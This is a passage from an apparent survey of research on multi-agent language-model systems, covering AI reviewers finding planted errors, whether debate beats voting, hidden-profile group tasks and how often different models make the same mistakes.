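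Even the best of these reviews found only about 1.4 of the five planted errors on average. They caught factual errors about half the time but usually missed problems that depended on where someone would use the work. Song's scoring counted real but unplanted faults as false alarms, so the F1 scores may be too low.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) also had models from other developers review the same 30 pieces of work. These were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper, weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed the work with and without the original request. Withholding the request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Flash and 2.2 for Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song proposes that a reviewer with no list of requirements to check has to judge the work itself. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance, and the gain for Flash falls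 to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

### Telling right from wrong

A reviewer that only gives a verdict can't break anything directly, but its verdict has to be reliable. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested whether it is, after finding that coding agents rarely notice their own mistakes. They gave ten agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. On average the agents completed 51% of the chains. Requests failed about twice as often when they started from broken code as when they started from working code.

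Cuadron and Gupta then asked whether a second agent could stop the mistakes from spreading. They paired wrong implementations from these runs with correct implementations of the same request by the same agent. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, without being told which agent had written them. Unlike the reviewers in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the models could write and run tests. The table shows results for five of the ten models.

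| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models approved almost everything, including most of the wrong code. The GPT models caught more of the wrong code but also rejected about half of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra accepted wrong and correct code at nearly the same rate. Overall, the models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

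In practice, more than half of an agent's work is usually right, which makes a strict reviewer's rejections of good work a bigger problem. If 75 of 100 submissions are right, then at the rates in the table, GPT-6 Astra would send back about 44 good submissions and at most 15 bad ones. Opus 5.5 would send back about six good and six bad submissions and let 19 bad ones through.

This was a hard test for the reviewers because the author agents had already submitted the wrong implementations as finished, often after their own tests had passed. Some of the code the reviewers rejected even though it passed the hidden tests may have had real faults that those tests didn't cover.

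The result weakens the case for giving reviewers tools, at least when the reviewers have to write the tests themselves. Their tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but the best model's tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only about 13% of pairs. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the request alone, and a correct implementation by a human developer passed those tests only 30% to 56% of the time. A reviewer that misreads the request will write a test that checks for the wrong thing.

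A reliable external check helped much more. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agents only that verification had failed and let them try one repair. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. For two models, one round of feedback that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds that only reported that verification had failed.

False alarms did little damage in this setup. When the researchers randomly told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed, the work was still correct after about 98% of the repair attempts. By contrast, Codex broke 12% of Claude's working programs when it reviewed them. The tasks were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a plausible reason for the gap is that the GPT models were repairing their own work and could run the code, while Codex was changing another model's code and could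 only read it. That favors sending objections back to the author over letting the reviewer rewrite the work.

### Finding bugs in real projects

Reviewers do much better when they list possible faults instead of giving a single verdict. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 past code changes, each containing a bug that people later fixed, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half. The researchers let a review agent explore the project as it stood at the time, without telling it that there was a bug. The agent wrote a ranked list of findings, and three other models judged whether any of the top five described the known bug.

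The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier. It found 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Combining human and agent reviews would have caught all of the first half and 64.2% of the second:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

The humans' own figure is 50% because the researchers built the benchmark with half of the bugs from each group. It doesn't measure how many bugs human reviewers normally catch, so the benchmark can't show that agents are better reviewers than people. The 64.2% is more informative, since those bugs had already got past a human review. Human reviewers tended to be relatively better at catching maintainability problems, such as code that would be hard to change later, while agents were relatively better at catching severe bugs and reliability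 problems.

The benchmark scores reviewers only on whether they found the known bug. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and the score doesn't show how many were false alarms. A reviewer can therefore have a high detection rate and still show the poor judgment that Cuadron and Gupta found. A developer still has to decide which of the six findings to act on, and an agent that acts on all of them may cause regressions.

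Agents that missed the bug had usually opened the file containing it. Across the models, agents opened that file in 95.6% of runs, reported something about it in 80.2%, and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of turns.

Some reviewer agents missed mistakes because they relied too much on the author's explanation or code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition did not do what it was supposed to do according to both a code comment and the author's description, but every model approved it. In another case, Opus 5 treated a faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

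But reviewers also missed bugs because they knew too little about the project. Detection fell by as much as 25.5% on two large private projects at one company, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines and more required knowledge of the project. Reviewers would probably do better with more information about the system and less of the author's account of why the change is right. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Song tested that combination directly.

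### Checking scientific papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were in citations, numbers, mathematics and general consistency, and ranged from subtle, such as changing a decimal in the abstract, to blatant, such as reversing the conclusion of a cited paper. Twelve systems reviewed both the altered papers and clean copies, which made it possible to measure false alarms.

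The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The gaps were about as large on the machine-learning papers. A 978-line prompt that told the models what to check helped the weaker models most.

Access to tools made little difference until a longer prompt led the reviewer to use them. The researchers ran Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it could run calculations and download papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no multi-line scripts and found 28.8% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 such scripts and found 61.0%. It also found more of the errors in numbers (91.1% against 79.1%) and mathematics (71.4% against 55.0%), which a script can check, than a single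 call to the same model with the same prompt. But it never downloaded a cited paper.

Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, has separate modules for each kind of error, and its citation module has to read the cited papers. In astrophysics, it found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, it found 53.3%, about the same as the best systems that were not required to look up sources. The researchers suggest that the models already knew the machine learning literature well enough to spot many errors from memory, which would explain why looking up the sources added little.

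False alarms were fairly rare, except among mathematical objections. Apart from two small models that other researchers had trained specifically for reviewing, every system had a false-alarm rate below 9% on astrophysics, and most were below 10% on machine learning. But among the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical objections to clean astrophysics papers and 67% of those to clean machine-learning papers were clearly wrong. Unlike Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers, these systems could point to a specific fault without having to decide whether the whole paper was right. The planted errors were also local, so the results don't show whether a reviewer would notice that an entire study was based on a bad idea.

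### A different model or a better one?

If author and reviewer agents on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, a reviewer on a different model should find more of the author's mistakes. Song's second study gives the most direct support for this. In the first run of each kind of review, a fresh session of Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 64 (42.7%), which was significantly fewer.

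But GPT-5.4 alone had found as many errors as the two Opus 4.6 reviews together, so it may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 29 pieces of work where all the sessions had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that was not significant. Gemini Flash, a cheaper model that also came from a different developer, scored no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

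Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also tended to miss the same errors. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, compared with the roughly 64% expected if their misses had been independent. Part of this overlap may only reflect how hard some errors are to find.

These comparisons depend on weak records. Of the study's 900 review sessions, the 360 by Opus 4.6 have no raw output, only summaries that another session of the model transcribed into files. These sessions include the run that Song excluded, and Song describes the rest as unverified rather than clean. Opus 4.6 also did unusually well in the first run, finding 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the next two. Depending on which runs Song paired, the mixed pair found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and two Opus 4.6 reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The mixed pair's advantage over two Opus 4.6 reviews is therefore more believable than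 its exact size.

A comparison by Yang and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of using different models from the effect of using more skilled ones. They had an agent running on GPT-5.6 collect three independent reviews and merge them into one list. In one version, all three reviews came from GPT-5.6. In the other, they came from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had found similar numbers of bugs when they worked alone. The results below show how often the top five findings included the known bug, averaged over the two kinds of bugs.

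| Review method | Bugs found | Cost compared with one review |
|---|---|---|
| One review by GPT-5.6 | 57% | 1× |
| Three reviews by GPT-5.6, merged | 61% | 3.6× |
| Three reviews by different models, merged | 60% | 3.5× |
| One review by GPT-5.6, with a prompt asking for more findings | 63% | 0.9× |

Mixing models brought no gain when the number of reviews was equal and the models were similarly skilled. One explanation is that the merging agent discarded findings that only one reviewer had made. Song's calculation left out such losses because it credited the pair with every error that either reviewer had found. A real team has to choose among the findings, so it may gain less than the combined coverage suggests.

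In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, each model judged code by all ten authors, including itself, which is another way to hold the reviewer's skill constant. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of those by other authors. A different reviewer would therefore have caught many mistakes that these models missed in their own code. But they also rejected 45% to 61% of the other authors' correct code, compared with 14% to 34% of their own. They were much more suspicious of other authors' code, but hardly better at telling correct code from wrong code. Opus 5.5 also accepted more of its own wrong code (91%) than of other authors' (75%).

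The better reviewer also depends on the task. Opus 4.7 was a much better reviewer than GPT-5.5 on Xiang and colleagues' programming problems, but GPT-5.5 found far more of the planted errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' papers when both models had the same short prompt. A developer can't assume the stronger author will be the stronger reviewer.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of changing the reviewer from Claude's much greater skill at the problems. Skepthical combines models from three companies and makes more calls than the systems it beat, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not compare it with a single-company team given the same budget. A cleaner experiment would use models equally skilled at the task, try every author-reviewer pairing, give each pairing the same budget, and count new errors as well as fixes.

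## Should agents work alone before they talk, or instead of talking?

Developers can keep all the members of a team apart, not just the author and the reviewer. Agents that never read each other's answers can't conform to them, but they can't share useful information either. Talking also takes computation that the team could use for more attempts at the task.

### Three ways to organize a team

Suppose five agents have to answer the same question. A developer can have them do one of the following:

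- Vote. The agents answer separately, and the most common answer wins. If there is nothing to count, as with an essay, a judge picks the best of the five.
- Debate. The agents answer separately, much as experts do in the Delphi method, then read each other's answers and revise their own. After one or more such rounds, the team votes.
- Discuss from the start. The agents share a conversation or a forum. The first to speak answers alone, but the second has already read the first one's message, and the fifth has read four.

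The first answers in a debate are the same ones a vote would use, so a developer who saves them can check later whether the debate improved on the vote. This check isn't possible when agents discuss from the start, because most of them never give an answer of their own.

### Why the budgets have to match

Debate is expensive mainly because of the reading. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the question takes 400 tokens and each answer takes another 400, so one separate answer costs 800. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the cost of a debate in which K agents each write T answers and read the others' previous answers each time. If the question takes c tokens and an answer takes ℓ, the total is

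KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ

With five agents giving three answers each, the total is 15 × 800 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 400 = 28,000 tokens. The same number of tokens would produce 35 separate answers. If the debate beats a single answer from one agent, the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than the talking.

A comparison with unequal token budgets can still show that a debate wasn't worthwhile, if a vote does as well with fewer tokens. But if the debate does better with more tokens, the comparison can't show whether a vote with the same budget would have caught up.

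Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this standard to the published results of nine studies. These included 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model and the study also reported a vote over several answers. In 53 of them, the team did no better than the vote. The nine studies aren't a fair sample, since six of them set out to check claims about teams skeptically. Most of the 53 wins over a single answer were also small enough to be noise.

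### Voting against debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and everyday reasoning. Each team had five copies of one small open-weight model. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
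| Vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote won even though it used only the agents' answers from before the debate. Much of Qwen's gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six sets, Qwen's vote and two-round debate were nearly tied, at 73.2% and 73.4%, while Llama's vote was still 2.5 points ahead. In contrast, Du and colleagues had found that a debate among copies of the 2023 version of ChatGPT easily beat a vote on arithmetic, so the result can depend on the model.

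Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of colored balls. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time. In a round of debate, it reads five answers, its own and those of four identical agents, and adds one ball to the urn for each. On average, three of the five are right, which makes 9 right balls out of 15, still 60%. If all five happen to be right, the belief rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%, and if only one is right, it falls to 7 out of 15, or 47%. Averaged over all possible rounds, the belief stays where it was, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale.

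Debate can therefore make the final vote less accurate even when each agent stays as accurate as before. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. If debate keeps each agent at 70% but makes all five agree, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

The agents in this model count answers but don't judge arguments. An agent that could recognize a better argument would give the right answer extra weight, so its belief would improve on average. The proof therefore applies only if arguments make no difference, and it takes experiments to find out whether they do. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, which suggests that arguments made little difference to the two models tested.

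They also used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 82.9%, well above the vote. Real teams have no answer key, so the researchers used the majority's answer instead. One rule made an agent keep its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority, and another made it adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, both rules brought Qwen to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% it got from voting without debate.

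In some other tests, debate did about as well as voting or slightly better. A larger Qwen model did about equally well with both methods. On medical questions, agents with different professional roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by voting.

Later experiments with matched budgets mostly had similar results. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), voting did at least as well as debate at 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better at only 0.5%. Voting's advantage was largest when budgets were tight, because agents that read each other's answers had fewer tokens left for reasoning, and it nearly disappeared when budgets were generous. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents that debated for three rounds beat a single agent by about 3 to 7 points on three of four tasks, averaged over 23 small models. That advantage disappeared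 against a vote over nine separate answers, which was 2.3 points better on everyday reasoning. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate was slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses that mostly canceled out.

Debate can also make wrong answers look more reliable. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 hard exam questions. They scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. But the debating team was unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers, so anyone who trusted unanimous answers would accept more wrong ones from the debating team.

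Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves a simple result that explains why talk adds so little here. If all the agents have the same question and documents, their messages can't contain information about the answer that this material lacks, because they derive everything they write from it. Debate could still help, because a model rarely gets everything out of a question on its first try and talking makes it work on the question for longer, but asking the model to try again by itself does that too.

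### Reconsidering alone

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they reconsider their answers together or alone. Each team had ten copies of a small open-weight model. Each copy answered every question three times, and then the team voted. In a debate, each agent read the other nine agents' reasoning and answers before its second and third tries. In isolated self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. The questions were grade-school math problems with unusually large numbers and hard exam questions in subjects such as physics and accounting. The last two columns of the table show how often an agent in a debate gave up a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one.

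| Questions and model | Debate | Alone | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Math, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Math, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Exam, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Exam, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
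| Exam, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Teams whose agents reconsidered alone did better than teams that debated in all six comparisons, although the two Llama gaps were small enough to be chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, and nearly all of the extra tokens were text the agents read rather than wrote.

The last two columns can be used to predict how another round of talk would change accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if agents fix a fraction f of their wrong answers and abandon a fraction b of their right ones, a round of talk lowers their average accuracy whenever it starts above f / (f + b). For Ministral on the math problems, the threshold is 10.7 / (10.7 + 70.0), or 13%. About a quarter of its answers were right before discussion and 14% were right at the end, compared with 37% when the copies of Ministral reconsidered alone.

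Agents sometimes did worse for reasons other than their teammates' mistakes. Qwen abandoned 6.2% of its right answers to the math problems when it reconsidered alone, compared with 6.9% in debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a version in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen's teams scored 63.2% on the math problems in that version, compared with 58.8% when they read reasoning about the problem they were solving. Ministral's teams scored 31.3%, well below the 48.3% they reached alone, so part of its collapse probably came from having a lot of other text to read.

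In 100 cases, Ministral's team solved a math problem when its agents reconsidered alone but failed it when they debated. In 56 of those cases, a majority of the debating agents had been right in the first round, so a vote before the debate would have succeeded.

An alternative that uses fewer tokens is to tell a single agent to work carefully and check its answer. With these instructions, one Qwen agent got 66.7% on the exam questions using 619 tokens per question, while the debate got 60.7% using 17,401. However, Ministral did worse on math with these instructions than without them.

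These models are far weaker than the leading ones, and weaker models may be worse at judging arguments. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran two small follow-ups. Copies of a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model conformed even more, and scored 58.6% by debating and 63.0% alone. Copies of Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, got 90% of the exam questions right after debating, 87% after reconsidering alone and 86% by voting immediately. On the math problems, debate scored slightly lower than both. Each test had only 100 questions, so the gain on the exam amounts to three or four questions, but debate might still work better for models that reason well.

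### Ideas and writing

Research proposals and stories have no single right answer, so a team working on them needs good options that differ from one another. Reading other agents' drafts can make those options more alike.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of agents write research proposals on 20 topics, mostly using the model DeepSeek-V3. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of texts contains. Teams that played junior researchers with no leader scored 8.08, compared with 4.65 for teams that played experts from different fields. Teams with a senior leader scored about as low as teams with no roles. The expert teams' proposals got higher quality ratings, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, but the ratings came from DeepSeek-V3 itself.

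Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing of ideas to expertise combined with hierarchy, not to expertise alone. In a follow-up where all agents spoke as equals, senior roles produced more varied proposals than junior ones. Adding agents barely helped. When teams grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

The remedy they tested, writing separately before discussion, borrows from the nominal groups that work for people. Teams that began this way started with the most varied ideas, much more varied than those from ordinary discussion. Models don't lose ideas while they wait to speak, as people do, so separate writing probably helps them by keeping the first idea shared from shaping the rest. This advantage was largest early on. Splitting the team into subgroups helped more in later rounds, when the subgroups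 kept criticizing each other's ideas while ordinary teams moved toward agreement. With the reasoning model o1-mini, however, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, although the roles in that comparison also differed.

Discussion can still improve the quality of each piece. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five copies of a small model on scientific ideas, argumentative essays, creative problem-solving and general creative writing. These tasks have no set answers to count votes for, so another copy of the model picked the best final text. A much larger model then rated quality on a 100-point scale. Debate scored 2.5 to 9.4 points higher than voting on every task, with both models tested. When people compared pairs of the texts, the rating model's preference matched the majority's 81% of the time, about as often as the people agreed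 with each other.

But debate generally produced less varied texts than voting. Nguyen and colleagues ran each method many times on the same prompt and measured how much the final texts differed, on a scale from 1, for five identical texts, to 5, for five completely different ones. Debate scored lower than voting in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the eighth. Most of the differences were small, and the largest was between 2.66 for voting and 2.44 for debate.

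They argue that the martingale result doesn't apply to writing because it assumes a fixed list of answers. An agent that reads a better essay can borrow a paragraph, so a text can improve without any agent changing its answer. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of talking from the effect of extra work. The voting team wrote five texts per prompt, and the debating team wrote fifteen. A fairer comparison would have been five agents that each revised their text twice without reading the others, but the researchers tested only a single agent revising alone.

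One method lets agents communicate but limits what they read. Each agent keeps an assigned way of thinking, such as logical, emotional or analogical, and reads only the two texts that differ most from its own. This raised variety by about a quarter over ordinary debate, with similar quality. In a small trial, people judged the set of texts more varied for 35 of 40 prompts.

### When agents know different things

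In the question-answering experiments, every agent had the same material. Talking is more useful when agents look in different places, as in a search for software security flaws. Anthropic compared two ways to run such a search on open-source projects with its model Claude Mythos Preview. In the independent search, Anthropic assigned each agent a section of code to examine, and the agents never communicated. In the coordinated search, 45 agents with identical instructions shared a forum, chose where to look in 15 projects and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real.

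The coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21. But the coordinating agents used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. Roughly half of the flaws they found were also outside the core directories, where the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods about equal in flaws found per token. Most of the difference in flaws found therefore comes from using more tokens and searching more widely.

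The coordinating agents missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so a developer who used both methods would have found 275. Coordination may also have helped because the agents built tools for themselves and specialized in particular kinds of flaws. The comparison doesn't show how much that mattered, because Anthropic didn't test 45 agents that were free to look anywhere but didn't communicate. Such agents might have crowded into the same files, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices.

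Hidden-profile tasks show more directly why agents sometimes have to talk. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, the set of 65 such tasks that Mansuri and colleagues later used. In one task, four agents must choose where to send a town's evacuees. All four know that West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. No single fact rules out the bridge or the tunnel, but the facts together rule out both and leave North Hill, which people can still reach by car.

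Voting fails on such a task because each agent alone has good reason to pick the wrong place. The table compares agents' results without discussion, after discussion, and when one agent had all the facts. The last row comes from a separate test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with five copies of one model.

| Test | No discussion | Group after discussion | One agent with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
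| Li and colleagues, 15 models | 8–22% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Not reported | About 85% | Near 100% |
| Anthropic, other Claude models | Not reported | 17–36% | Near 100% |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 18.2% | 92.5% |

In Anthropic's experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, in 400 trials per model. With most models, the groups picked the better option less often than the 50% expected by chance, even after talking. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did far better, which shows that agents running a strong model can pool their information, but they still did worse than a single agent that had all of it.

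In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, a vote over 30 separate answers used nearly as many tokens as the debate but was right only 1% of the time. Each agent was usually wrong, so adding votes would only make the result worse. The debate was right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, and agents that read messages about unrelated questions scored 24.8%. The debate may have helped partly by distracting agents from the wrong answer rather than by spreading facts. In 94% of the questions, at least one agent left out some of its private facts.

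Li and colleagues found that groups did poorly mainly because agents didn't volunteer their facts, though agents could use the facts once they were shared. On 18 of the tasks, ordinary discussion brought groups of GPT-4.1 to the right answer 3.7% of the time. When the researchers put all of each agent's facts into its first message, the rate rose to 92.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 17.3% to 98.2%.

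A gentler procedure worked nearly as well. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. This raised GPT-4.1 to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 72.7%, and the agents never learned that their information differed. Simply assigning a dissenter was less dependable. On three tasks, one adversarial agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1 from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89% to 31%.

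More talk and more agents didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 15 rounds of discussion and fell at 20. Groups of three were right 51% of the time and groups of seven only 2%, although the larger groups worked on different tasks. GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the benchmark, and the researchers kept only the tasks it failed when given partial facts, so the low scores may exaggerate how badly groups usually do.

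### When to vote and when to talk

Agents that hold the same evidence should usually answer separately and vote, and a developer with money left over should use it to collect more separate answers or let each agent check its own work. Agents that hold different evidence need to talk, because no voting method can recover a fact that none of the votes reflects. The evidence for voting comes mostly from small models and questions with one right answer. Talking has stronger support in principle than in practice, since most of the groups that needed to talk did it badly.

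Before setting up a discussion, a developer should consider whether one agent could read everything. In all three hidden-profile studies, one agent with all the facts beat the group, and in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test it used 777 tokens while the group used 23,604. Discussion makes more sense when the material is too large for one agent, or when agents discover facts as they work. Agents that start with identical instructions soon hold different evidence if they open different files or run different tests, so a team may need to work silently at first and talk later.

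When agents do talk, they should probably exchange facts before conclusions, as in the procedure that worked for Li and colleagues. Sharing a conclusion without the facts behind it encourages conformity, and in the model by Mansuri and colleagues a correct minority can't spread its answer if its members keep quiet. Asking for separate answers first takes little extra work and lets the team fall back on a vote. When the task is writing or generating ideas, separate drafts also preserve variety, and a short discussion afterward may improve the draft the team chooses.

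Agents that run on different models fall between the two cases. Even when they read the same document, they can draw on different knowledge because their models had different training.

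## Does mixing different models reduce shared errors?

A mixed team can reduce shared errors only if its models make different mistakes. Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, because the companies trained them on much of the same public text. The team also needs a way to use the models' differences, since an agent that is right doesn't help if its teammates are wrong and outvote it.

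### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, mostly using data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both had missed. Including the questions both got right would have made any two good models look alike.

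| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer, average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both picked a wrong option at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which lowers that rate to one in nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM picked the same wrong option more often than chance would predict.

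Some of these matches would have been hard to foresee. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers know of no public connection between the two models, but pairing them would have added almost no variety.

Kim and colleagues estimated what makes two models' mistakes similar. On HELM, the main factor was accuracy. Two average models from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 7 points and a shared underlying architecture added 8, while the same increase in both models' accuracy added 5. A developer who picks the best model from each of three companies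 therefore avoids the shared errors that come from using one company, but may get others because all three models are highly accurate.

The leaderboard models are much weaker than today's. If higher accuracy does make models' mistakes more alike, current models may overlap more on the questions they still miss, but these data cannot show whether they do.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate a job market. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some were presumably poor candidates whom every firm should have rejected. But the models' differences from human ratings were also correlated,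 at about 0.65 for average models from different companies, so the firms were partly repeating one another's misjudgments.

### Hard questions make models fail together

Two models can miss the same questions without having anything else in common. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and each model misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each misses 30% overall. If difficulty played no part, both would miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the questions. They actually both miss

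0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 13%

even though neither model's mistakes depend on the other's.

Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to remove the effect of question difficulty. They collected past results for 395 models on 27,842 questions and scored each pair's agreement on a scale where zero means the two models fail together only as often as their separate failure rates predict. The median pair scored 0.498. They then fitted a statistical model, of the kind exam boards use, that estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. After this adjustment, the median correlation between two models' failures was −0.018, which is close to zero.

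The evidence for this result is limited. The website Future Shock published the study, and the released files let outsiders check the reported figures but not rerun the analysis from the raw data. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. Its authors describe it as a study of a limited set of models and don't offer it as a rule for building teams.

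The adjustment can also hide shared errors, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. Suppose nearly every model has learned from the same web pages that a general won a battle he actually lost. Nearly every model then misses the question about the battle, so the adjustment treats the question as hard and removes the shared error along with the difficulty. A correlation near zero therefore shows only that pairs of models share few errors beyond those most models share, and a team of different models may still have no member that knows the general lost.

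The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. More attempts or more careful reasoning may answer a question that is merely hard, but correcting a false belief that all the models hold requires a source from outside the team or a model that doesn't share it.

Zinner and Beacon Bot also gave ten models 1,500 new questions. This time, a small dependence between models from different families remained after the adjustment (coefficient 0.068, margin of error 0.039 to 0.093).

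### Eight AI reviewers and their human counterparts

Comparing models with human reviewers can help show whether models make the same errors only because some scientific papers are hard to judge. Those papers should be hard for people too, so if models' errors are much more alike than people's on the same papers, difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

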